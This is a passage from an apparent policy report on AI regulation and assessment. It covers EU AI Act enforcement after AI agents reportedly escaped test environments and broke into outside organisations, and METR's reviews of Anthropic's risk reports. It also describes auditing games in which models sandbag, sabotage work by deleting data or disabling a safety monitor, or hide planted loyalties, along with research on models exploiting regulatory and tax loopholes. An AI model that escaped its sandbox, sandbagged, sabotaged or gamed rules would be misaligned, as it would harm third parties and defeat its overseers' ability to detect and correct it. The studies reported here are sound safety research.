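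More specialised tests have filled much of the gap, and some already existed in 2025. METR, a non-profit research group that evaluates AI, released RE-Bench in 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research tasks. In 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers. SHADE-Arena, also from 2025, measures whether an agent can carry out a secret task without a monitor noticing. METR has since gone beyond benchmarks with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

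A company can now test for all three capabilities that scored zero. But the Code doesn't specify which of these tests to use or what result would be too dangerous, so two companies with the same result could make different release decisions.

### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

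Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case. The company had found the first three by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found some that the search had missed, which included an incident from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January incident was already six months old at the time of the first search, and it might have stayed unknown if METR hadn't been due to receive the data.

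The Commission used its new powers to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asked whether models run in environments they can't escape, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

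Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to the hacking incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews story, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office considered them insufficient. On 9 October, the Commission's panel of independent scientists held a special meeting on loss of control. Its members were concerned that many incidents might go unreported.

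On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the answers. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. It has not found that either company broke the rules.

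Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to count an agent's escape from a test as the company putting it into service.

The text gives him solid support. The Act exempts testing before release, and its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Preamble Recitals*, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The testing exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose to gather data. An accidental intrusion into another company's computers doesn't fit that definition well.

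A Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office wouldn't enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

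Article 55 may be the Commission's best support. It requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models. The word "development" would seem to have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. Scannell's side could reply that the word refers to dangers built into a model during development that remain when customers get it.

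The Commission's case looks stronger for a model that later went on sale than for a prototype that never did. The January incident, for example, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The companies could also argue that the Commission can't fine them for events before 2 August, when its powers began. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, though a cautious company might do that without accepting that the Act applied.

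If Scannell is right, these incidents were out of scope, and stricter safety duties for released models wouldn't have covered them. If the Commission is right, the companies may have broken an existing duty. No court has ruled on which reading is correct.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Some of the most detailed public evidence about these companies comes from reports they publish under their own policies. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, argues that there is little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. It breaks the argument into numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic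 believes.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument and agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

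Anthropic published what its policy required, and a well-informed reader still couldn't rule out the danger. This isn't a lawful gap, because nobody showed that the models were unsafe. But if Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk, the company could have written much the same report about a more dangerous model. METR's reason for agreeing will also weaken as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. METR made small edits after hearing from the company and says its conclusions didn't change.

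METR has criticized other parts of these reports. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research. In November, after seeing far more internal data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

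METR's greater access didn't give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe what was missing, but anyone outside the two organisations has to take much of the reasoning on trust.

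## Tests of AI assessors with planted faults

Researchers can test whether an assessor would notice a danger, which METR doubted in Anthropic's case, by planting a fault. They build a file or a model with a known defect, give it to an assessor who hasn't been told about the defect, and count what the assessor finds. They often include clean examples too, because an assessor who rejected everything would catch every fault. GAO did something similar with its invented appliances, but the assessors in these experiments are researchers, lawyers or AI systems rather than unsuspecting officials.

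### Breaches described in the paperwork

Assessing a system against the AI Act takes expensive expert time, so companies and regulators are interested in having language models do it. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models judge compliance from a provider's documentation. Almost no real documentation is public, so the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional high-risk systems with eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. Each excerpt covered one of five articles: 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (logs), 14 (human oversight) or 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity).

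GPT-4.1 mini first described a system, then worked out how it might break the article, and then wrote documentation to match. The researchers steered 40 excerpts towards compliance and 80 towards a breach, and asked for realistic, subtle breaches. In one excerpt, a traffic-safety system was trained mainly on data from wealthy central districts. Suburbs and poorer areas had about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system scored the risk of incidents there 17% lower on average. The documentation disclosed all of this, along with an incomplete fix and a warning to users.

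Six people with legal training, from a law student to qualified lawyers, then judged the excerpts. Each excerpt was scored by three of them, from 1 (a very low probability of compliance) to 5 (a very high one). The three who scored the traffic system gave it 2, 3 and 3, so none of them was sure that it broke Article 10, although GPT-4.1 mini had written the excerpt to include a breach of it.

The experts' agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues consider this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. One unusually strict expert and one unusually lenient one account for part of the disagreement, and without them the figure rises to 0.786. The widest split was over the risk management of a credit-scoring system. Two experts gave it a 5 and would have passed the file, while the third gave it a 1, judging that it very probably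 broke the law.

The experts' scores also suggest that some planted breaches went unnoticed. Of the 360 scores, 154 were favourable (a 4 or a 5), but only 120 were for excerpts steered towards compliance. At least 34 favourable scores therefore went to excerpts that were supposed to contain a breach. Either the experts missed those breaches or GPT-4.1 mini didn't write them into the file clearly enough. Marino and colleagues compare each language model with the median of the three experts' scores rather than with the planted breach, so their results measure agreement with lawyers, not the share of breaches found.

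These are the results for four of the ten models:

| Language model | Agreement with experts (1 is perfect) | Scored higher than experts | Scored lower than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts on all but seven excerpts. When GPT-4o and o3 mini disagreed with the experts, their scores were usually too lenient, which is the more dangerous mistake for an assessor. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh made its scores less lenient but reduced their overall agreement with the experts' scores. All ten models are more than a year old, and current ones may well do better.

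Marino and colleagues planted breaches only in the systems, which is the main limit of the test and one that a more capable model wouldn't remove. Their instructions ruled out lies and missing details in the documentation, so an assessor could find every breach by reading carefully, as the notified body could have done with the toxic metal ions in the hip dossier. AIReg-Bench contains no files like the emergency-call file, from which the company left out its 55% figure.

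The excerpts are also simpler than real files. The experts mostly found them plausible, with a median score of 4 out of 5, but compliance professionals told the researchers that real assessments involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators. An assessor who can ask "How did you test this?" might discover something the file leaves out.

### Online compliance checkers

A small company without a lawyer may use a free online tool meant to tell it what the AI Act requires. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) found 45 such tools and examined 12. Eight are questionnaires, two are chatbots, and two analyse technical material such as test results or a model's documentation. The European Commission runs one of the questionnaires. Another, from a non-profit organisation, had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

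The table shows how many tools of each kind cover some of the Act's main provisions:

| Provision | Questionnaires (8) | Chatbots (2) | Technical tools (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, banned practices | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Article 6, high-risk classification | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Article 9, risk management | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Article 10, data | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Article 12, logs | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Article 14, human oversight | 1 | 2 | 2 |
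| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Most questionnaires tell a company which category its system falls into but don't cover the requirements that would make the system safer. The chatbots' full marks are less impressive than they look, because a chatbot can mention nearly any article if asked, and what it covers may depend on how the user words the question.

Tao and colleagues ran six invented systems through the eight questionnaires and collected 48 reports. The systems included a CV screener, a spam filter and a tool that reads employees' emotions at work, which the Act bans. That tool was the closest thing to a planted fault, and at least one questionnaire flagged the ban and advised the user to reconsider the system. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a word expressing doubt or a condition, such as "may" or "if". Some of this caution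 is reasonable, but a company told that certain duties "may apply" still has to find out whether they do. Only four of the eight questionnaires produced reports that established whether the user was a provider or a deployer, which determines the duties that apply.

The researchers didn't calculate how often the tools disagreed or misclassified a system. They give examples instead:

- One questionnaire classified any real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban is limited to law enforcement in public places.
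- A chatbot called a system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. The second answer was correct.
- In another conversation, a chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected.

All three mistakes were too strict, so they might cost a company money but wouldn't put an unsafe product on the market. A chatbot that gives way to objections could also be too lenient. Tao and colleagues warn that users could leave out facts or keep asking until they get the answer they want. None of the 12 tools checked whether the user's information was complete or consistent before using it. The emergency-call company could answer every question truthfully, learn that its software was high-risk, and never have to say how accurate the software was for any particular illness.

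The researchers inspected the tools in September 2025, so the tools' owners may have improved them since.

### Faults trained into a model

An assessor who suspects that a file is incomplete has to examine the system itself. Researchers study how well this works through "auditing games", in which one team trains a fault into a model and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the model's hidden aim was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. Three of the four teams found this aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

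Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play it many times. Anthropic reported in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) that a single agent found the hidden aim 13% of the time, while many agents working in parallel and pooling their findings found it 42% of the time. Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

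Sheshadri and colleagues tried many more faults. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. After each run, the agent could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success. A real certifier that gave a company ten guesses, nine of them wrong, would be much less useful than a success on this test suggests.

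### What more access achieved

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It reliably found behaviours that appear in many answers, such as flattery, but often missed those that depend on the topic or the user.

Assessors who only talk to a model can miss a rarer fault. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built models that covertly favoured one politician, but only in particular circumstances. They tried five ways of prompting the models to reveal this, and varied how much the auditor knew. All five methods had a detection rate of 0% when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and also when the auditor knew the circumstances in which the loyalty appeared. When the auditor instead knew which politician the model favoured, the rate was between 0% and 17%, depending on the model and the method, but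 few real assessors would start with such a specific suspicion.

The best tool in AuditBench, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, raised the agent's success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did less well, and some gave the agent false leads, but they helped with certain faults. For example, one group of models criticised AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific laws. Using plain conversation, the agent identified this in one of 16 runs on one such model. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes internal activity in words, but it also succeeded in 15 with either of two tools that only varied the prompts. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

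Human experts have also struggled to interpret a model's internal activity. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at Britain's AI Security Institute with five models. Two of them "sandbagged", meaning they scored lower on some tests than they could have. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, question the models and measure their internal activity, and they classified one of the five correctly. They accused all three harmless models of sandbagging, partly because of odd but innocent habits in the models' answers. They were also confident that only one model was fit for release, and that model was a sandbagger. The measurements of internal activity correctly pointed to one of the two sandbaggers, but they also raised false alarms, so the auditors gave them little weight.

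The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer sharply raised the scores of the sandbagger they had cleared, which exposed it. But they became less sure about the sandbagger they had caught earlier, and still accused two harmless models. They finished with two correct out of five, slightly worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues think that with time for more training runs, the auditors would probably have caught both sandbaggers and cleared another harmless model. However, training improved some of the harmless models too, so a higher score doesn't prove that a model had been holding back.

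Access to the training data has produced some of the clearest gains. Lamerton and Roger had a language model read samples of the data used to train their disloyal models and rate how concerning each sample was. It picked out planted examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms than when they were common. In the game that Anthropic's agents replayed, the two abilities that mattered most were searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal workings, so the poor results for such inspection in AuditBench don't hold for every fault.

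These results give some support to Annex VII of the AI Act, which lets a notified body see the data more readily than the trained model. But the data may not be enough. A provider that builds on another company's general-purpose model may not have that model's data, and a provider that planted a fault could remove the incriminating examples before handing the data over. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is why *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that finding no failures is now weak evidence.

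Most unsafe products would be easier to catch than these models, because nobody has trained the products to conceal anything. For instance, an assessor who had the emergency-call software's test data and the hospital diagnoses wouldn't need to look inside the model or retrain it to find the fault.

### How hard the testers made it

Auditors' success in these games depends heavily on the faults the testers choose. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They prepared two harmless models and three that sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data or disabling a safety monitor. A human auditor working with an AI agent sorted all five correctly within two hours, whereas the auditors at the AI Security Institute had 240 person-hours and got two right. Anthropic's auditor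 wasn't necessarily better, because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did and some stated their intentions outright.

Planted faults may also differ from those that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planting a fault through a short round of extra training can leave traces that make it easier to find. An accidental fault might be more diffuse, and the testers might never have thought to plant it.

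None of these studies tested a notified body or an ISO auditor. Treutlein and colleagues came closest to testing an assessor's normal work, because the auditor, Sam Bowman, has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. But he also co-wrote the paper, and Anthropic was testing itself.

Without Bowman's help, the AI agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two and had usually flagged it correctly in its notes on individual conversations, but it left this evidence out when it condensed thousands of conversations into a report. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

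## Why written rules leave gaps, and how well AI finds them

More careful assessors would catch more breaches, but they could do little about a dangerous system that breaks no rule. Lawyers and economists worked out decades ago why written rules leave such gaps. More recently, researchers have used language models to search for them.

### Precise rules and broad standards

Lawyers call a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed a standard. (This is a different meaning of "standard" from technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001.) In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the American legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides afterwards what a standard required.

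A rule costs more to write, because someone has to study the problem in advance. A standard costs more to use, because people have to guess how a court would apply it and each court has to decide what it requires. Kaplow concludes that rules tend to be cheaper when many people do much the same thing, and standards when the conduct is rare or varied.

The AI Act contains both rules and standards. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a rule, while its requirement of "an appropriate level of accuracy" is a broad standard. A harmonised standard that set a minimum accuracy would, despite its name, turn that requirement into something like a rule.

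A precise rule also shows a firm exactly what it has to change. Firms can then use the letter of the law to escape its control without breaking it, a practice close to avoision that Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan call "creative compliance" in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). They studied British companies that kept debts off their balance sheets, for instance by borrowing through a company that they controlled but that didn't meet the legal definition of a subsidiary.

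Regulators responded with broad principles, such as putting a deal's substance before its form. McBarnet and Whelan doubted that this would last. Firms ask what a principle means, regulators publish guidance, and the guidance becomes a new set of rules to work around. The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, with their lists of examples, could also become rules that firms work around.

### A test that covers one of two hazards

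Gaps also arise because some things are easier to measure than others. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured tasks, the employee neglects the rest. Teachers paid by test scores, for example, may teach less of what the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can work better than a bonus.

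Suppose the emergency-call company has 10 units of safety effort to divide between ordinary ranking mistakes (hazard A) and atypical heart attacks (hazard B). Each hazard causes harm equal to (10 − effort)², so the first units of effort on each help most. An even split leaves 25 + 25 = 50 points of harm, the lowest possible total. But the official test measures only hazard A, and a higher score brings in customers. A company that cares only about sales puts all 10 units into A, which leaves 0 + 100 = 100 points of harm.

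A company that also pays for some of the harm, perhaps through lawsuits, chooses a split in between. If it earns *w* per unit of effort on A and loses *k* per point of harm, it does best by putting 5 + *w*/(4*k*) units into A, up to the maximum of 10. When *w* is eight times *k*, it puts 7 units into A and 3 into B.

| Situation | Effort on A | Effort on B | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test; company splits 10 units evenly | 5 | 5 | 50 |
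| Test rewards every unit on A; company cares only about sales | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Same test; *w* is eight times *k* | 7 | 3 | 58 |
| Pass mark that takes 6 units on A; company bears some of the harm | 6 | 4 | 52 |
| No test; company spends only 4 units | 2 | 2 | 128 |

The test makes things worse only under certain assumptions. First, the company must have a fixed amount of effort to spend. If it would have spent only 4 units without a test, even a test of hazard A alone that gets it to spend 10 reduces the harm from 128 to 100. Second, work on A must do little to reduce B, although better training data might well reduce both. Third, the reward for a high score must outweigh the company's own reasons to worry about B. A pass mark does less damage than a reward for every extra point, because the company can stop once it has passed.

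Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. An AI developer could have a separate team for hazards that no official test covers, and judge that team by something other than test scores.

### A search of 72 simulated rulebooks

AI developers have the same problem with their own models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Models often learn to score well without doing what the developer wanted, which is called reward hacking. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) found that models can also take advantage of ambiguous instructions that conflict with their goals.

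A regulation resembles a scoring system, since it attaches rewards and penalties to things that someone can measure. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (June 2026), Liu, Mou and colleagues tested whether a model trained to score well would also exploit loopholes in regulations. They built 72 simulated settings, called SocioHack. For 32 of them, they took real rules that people had exploited and removed the amendments that later closed the loopholes. These include US rules on drug patents and on share sales by company insiders, and private rules such as airlines' ticket conditions and the salary cap in NBA basketball. In another 20, a language model planted loopholes of known types in realistic institutions. The last 20 are the same settings rewritten as fantasy or science fiction, with institutions such as guilds and magical academies.

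The researchers trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model. In each round, it reads the rules, its role and the scoring criteria, then writes six plans. The researchers ask it to score well and don't mention loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identifies the actions in each plan, applies a fixed description of their consequences, and calculates a score. A plan that breaks a current rule earns no reward. Other plans earn more the higher they rank among the six, with a bonus for beating the best score so far. Training then adjusts Qwen towards the plans that earned most. Gemini also writes a new rule, or patch, for each loophole Qwen has exploited, and Qwen reads the expanded rules in the next round.

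After ten rounds, or 60 plans per setting, the researchers counted how many of the removed amendments matched a loophole that Qwen had exploited. They compared this with three methods that used the same number of plans but didn't train the model:

| Method | Historical loopholes found | Strategies matching a real amendment | Planted loopholes found, realistic settings | Planted loopholes found, fictional settings |
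|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with rewards | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| 60 plans at once, no feedback | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Combining and altering the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Repeated prompting with new patches | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |

Training gave the best results on the historical rules. But the untrained model had already found more than half of the loopholes in those rules when the researchers collected 60 plans from it, so most of the ability was there before training. Four other open models, trained the same way, found between 46% and 52% of the loopholes.

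The usual safeguards did little. The model often refused when the researchers told it outright to hack the system, but almost never when they told it to maximise a score. When they asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. Schneier (2026) writes in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* that when he began writing in 2021 about AI systems hacking other systems on their own, without malice, the idea was mostly science fiction, and that he now sees it happening more and more.

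### What patching did

Liu and colleagues ran five of the historical settings for 100 rounds to see whether the loopholes would run out, and they didn't. By the end, the model had found 65 in the airline rules, 64 in the drug-patent rules and 12 in the NBA rules. Many of Gemini's patches banned one form of a trick but not the underlying mechanism, so later plans could reuse it in wording that looked more compliant. Liu and colleagues conclude that patching and loophole-finding don't settle into a stable state.

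Their figures are somewhat more encouraging for regulators than that. The best score came in the first half of every run, and in four of the five settings no plan in the final round was valid. Six plans are a small sample, and long training can degrade a model, but the patches seem to have made the loopholes less rewarding. The patches also came from a language model that had to write one after every exploit, whereas a legislature can take a year to redesign the rule.

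Heavier penalties had less effect. The researchers multiplied the penalties in the scoring criteria by up to 20, which delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. This fits the theory of creative compliance, since a large fine doesn't deter a firm that has found a way to avoid it.

### How people checked the results

Language models did nearly all the scoring, so Liu and colleagues checked samples of it against human judgement. For 100 pairs of a strategy and an amendment, two people independently decided whether the strategy exploited the loophole the amendment had closed. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini's classification matched the final human one on 93 of the 100. In three of the seven mistakes, Gemini classified a strategy as exploiting the loophole when it merely did what the amendment required.

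Two people also checked each of Gemini's translations of 64 plans into actions, and accepted them 89.8% of the time. This figure includes 18 plans in which Gemini found no relevant action, and everyone agreed with those. For the other 46, both people accepted the translation in 34 cases (74%). That is less reassuring because the model's rewards depended on these translations.

The model might also have learned Gemini's quirks instead of weaknesses in the rules. To test this, the researchers showed it two plans and asked which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. But a model can learn to produce plans that a judge scores highly without being able to predict which plans will score higher, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

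### From simulations to real law

The matching was also lenient in places. One airline plan matched nine of the ten amendments. It recommends "hidden city" tickets, where a traveller books a connecting flight and gets off at the connection, and gives advice on hand luggage, fuel surcharges, frequent-flyer accounts and booking early in a private browser window. Much of this is familiar travel advice, and a plan that lists many known tricks can score well without a new idea.

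Qwen may have read about the historical loopholes during its original training. In the drug-patent setting, the patches appeared in roughly the order of the real reforms. The first was a limit that Congress enacted in 2003. Next came restrictions on paying rivals to delay generic drugs, a practice the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. The last were reforms that Congress has debated but not passed. Liu and colleagues treat these unenacted reforms as a sign of novelty, but Qwen may have read about them too, since the bills are public.

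The results from the fictional settings partly address this objection, because loopholes in an invented guild weren't in any model's training data. The untrained model still found 60.6% of them, so it wasn't relying only on its memory of particular laws. But the model trained with rewards found fewer, 52.1%, which weakens the claim that rewards drive the discovery. A model trained on the historical settings did over 15 points better on the planted loopholes than one trained directly on the fictional ones, although this comparison uses the first model's best point in training. The planted loopholes may also be easier to find, since a language model wrote them to fit a list of ten standard types.

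These simulations have no court or enforcer. A loophole works until a patch closes it, and the patch affects only later plans. A real court can reinterpret the existing rule and apply its reading to a firm's past conduct, as Ford found with its vans. SocioHack is therefore decent evidence that a cheap model can suggest ways around a rule, but much weaker evidence that those ways would work.

Tests on actual statutes address that question more directly. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, reconstructed 36 real US tax strategies, mostly from the tax authority's public list of abusive schemes. They gave two models the relevant law, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal, but none of the steps. A tax expert graded the models' strategies. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 that fully worked and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced seven.

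One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. Several investors share a fund that holds two bets, and one bet must lose as much as the other gains. For example, the taxpayer owns 80% of the fund when it closes the losing bet, for a loss of $100. The other investors then put in more money, which cuts the taxpayer's share to 20%, and the fund closes the winning bet for a gain of $100. The taxpayer reports a loss of $80 and a gain of $20, although the bets cancelled out. In a later article, *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2025), the same researchers say that, as far as they know, this is the first publicly disclosed tax strategy to come from an AI.

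The models were much worse at recognising bad strategies. When the expert changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that it clearly failed, Claude 4 still rated 20 as arguable, and OpenAI's o3 accepted 12. A firm using these models would have needed an expert to sort the results, and many US tax lawyers charge over $1,000 an hour. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may require less expert review.

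Another approach is to translate the law into a formal language, which makes the search more rigorous. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025) presents a prototype for policymakers that does this and then searches for profitable sequences of actions. The translation is slow and expensive, though. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) describes similar tools that programmers use to prove that software is safe, and expects machines to find legal loopholes before lawyers do.

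Finding a flaw by reading a statute seems harder than inventing a strategy. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, had lawyers plant flaws in real legislation, such as a slightly altered definition that made a range of harmful conduct legal. The best of six models, also from 2025, found 10% of the flaws, with a wide margin of error. Each test had only one correct answer, whereas a model in SocioHack had 60 attempts and could match any of several amendments.

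In more recent work quoted in *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026), researchers used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law that is in force. As far as they know, none had been recorded before. They published only those that they thought would do no serious harm. They also say that courts block most exploits through interpretation, so a judge might not let anyone use a vulnerability on their list.

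### General anti-avoidance rules

Tax authorities have dealt with creative compliance for much longer than AI regulators, and their main legal answer is the general anti-avoidance rule. Despite its name, it is a broad standard applied on top of thousands of precise rules. Article 6 of the EU's Anti-Tax Avoidance Directive (2016) requires member states, when calculating a company's tax, to ignore any arrangement that isn't genuine and has as one of its main purposes a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the law. An arrangement counts as genuine if the company had "valid commercial reasons which reflect economic reality".

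Section 7701(o) of the US tax code has included a similar test since 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for it, apart from the effect on federal income tax. Two bets that cancel out and serve only to create a paper loss would be an obvious target.

Such rules make the law less predictable. A business that chooses the cheaper of two lawful structures can't always tell whether an authority will later call its choice abusive. Britain therefore limited its 2013 rule to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and the tax authority must consult an independent panel before using it. In *Canada Trustco* (2005), Canada's Supreme Court ruled that taxpayers get the benefit of the doubt when abuse is unclear. These limits protect honest businesses but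 also make it easier for others to exploit gaps in the law.

The AI Act has no general rule of this kind, although Article 80 provides for fines when a provider misclassifies a system to escape the high-risk requirements. An authority could also rely on the EU courts' general principle against abuse of law. In *Emsland-Stärke* (2000), a German company claimed export subsidies for starch products that went to Switzerland and came straight back. The Court of Justice held that the company had to repay the money if it had met the formal conditions artificially to gain an advantage the rules weren't meant to give.

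A bank that sends its loan files abroad so that an analyst can approve every score looks rather like the starch exporter, but no court has applied the principle to the AI Act. The court in the starch case also distinguished repayment from a penalty, which would need a clear legal basis. An authority might therefore be able to make the bank follow the Act but not fine it for the period before.

Anti-avoidance rules usually depend on purpose, which is harder to prove when software does the planning. A firm could truthfully say it asked a model for the cheapest design and never mentioned the law, much as Liu and colleagues never mentioned loopholes. A court could still infer the purpose from a feature that makes no sense except as a way around a rule. But anti-avoidance rules don't cover a provider that isn't avoiding anything, such as the emergency-call company that never looked for atypical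 heart attacks.

### Who gains from cheaper loopholes

Regulators can use the same models as firms, and they have some advantages. They write the rules, so they can search a draft for loopholes before it becomes law. They can require a licence for an activity, which leaves less room for workarounds than a list of prohibited acts. They can also set up specialist tribunals to hear disputes. A rich government can outspend most companies and might get earlier access to the strongest models. AI could also ease Kaplow's trade-off. If a model reliably predicted how judges would apply a broad standard, a firm could consult it before acting, although people might object to a model having that much influence over what the law means.

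Firms have other advantages. They can adopt a new tool without a public consultation, and they can study the published law while regulators see little of what firms are planning. A firm needs only one good loophole, so the regulator has to close them all. Much of the law also works partly because few people can afford a lawyer who could find a way around it. Unlike most firms, AI developers can use the product a regulator wants to control to write legal arguments against that control.

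Broad standards could also become less effective. They suit unusual cases that a court can examine one at a time. If thousands of firms each made a plausible new argument, the courts would take years to hear them, and the firms could continue what they were doing in the meantime.

Automated compliance tools could leave gaps even when they are built with good intentions. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, propose a program with two parts, an "Inspector" that checks an AI system against the law and a "Mechanic" that repairs the system until it passes. They want to correct breaches faster than human staff can, perhaps before any harm occurs. But if the Inspector measured only overall accuracy, the repairs could stop while the system still missed atypical heart attacks. Marino and Lane also warn that an Inspector with incomplete information could pass a system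 that breaks the rules.

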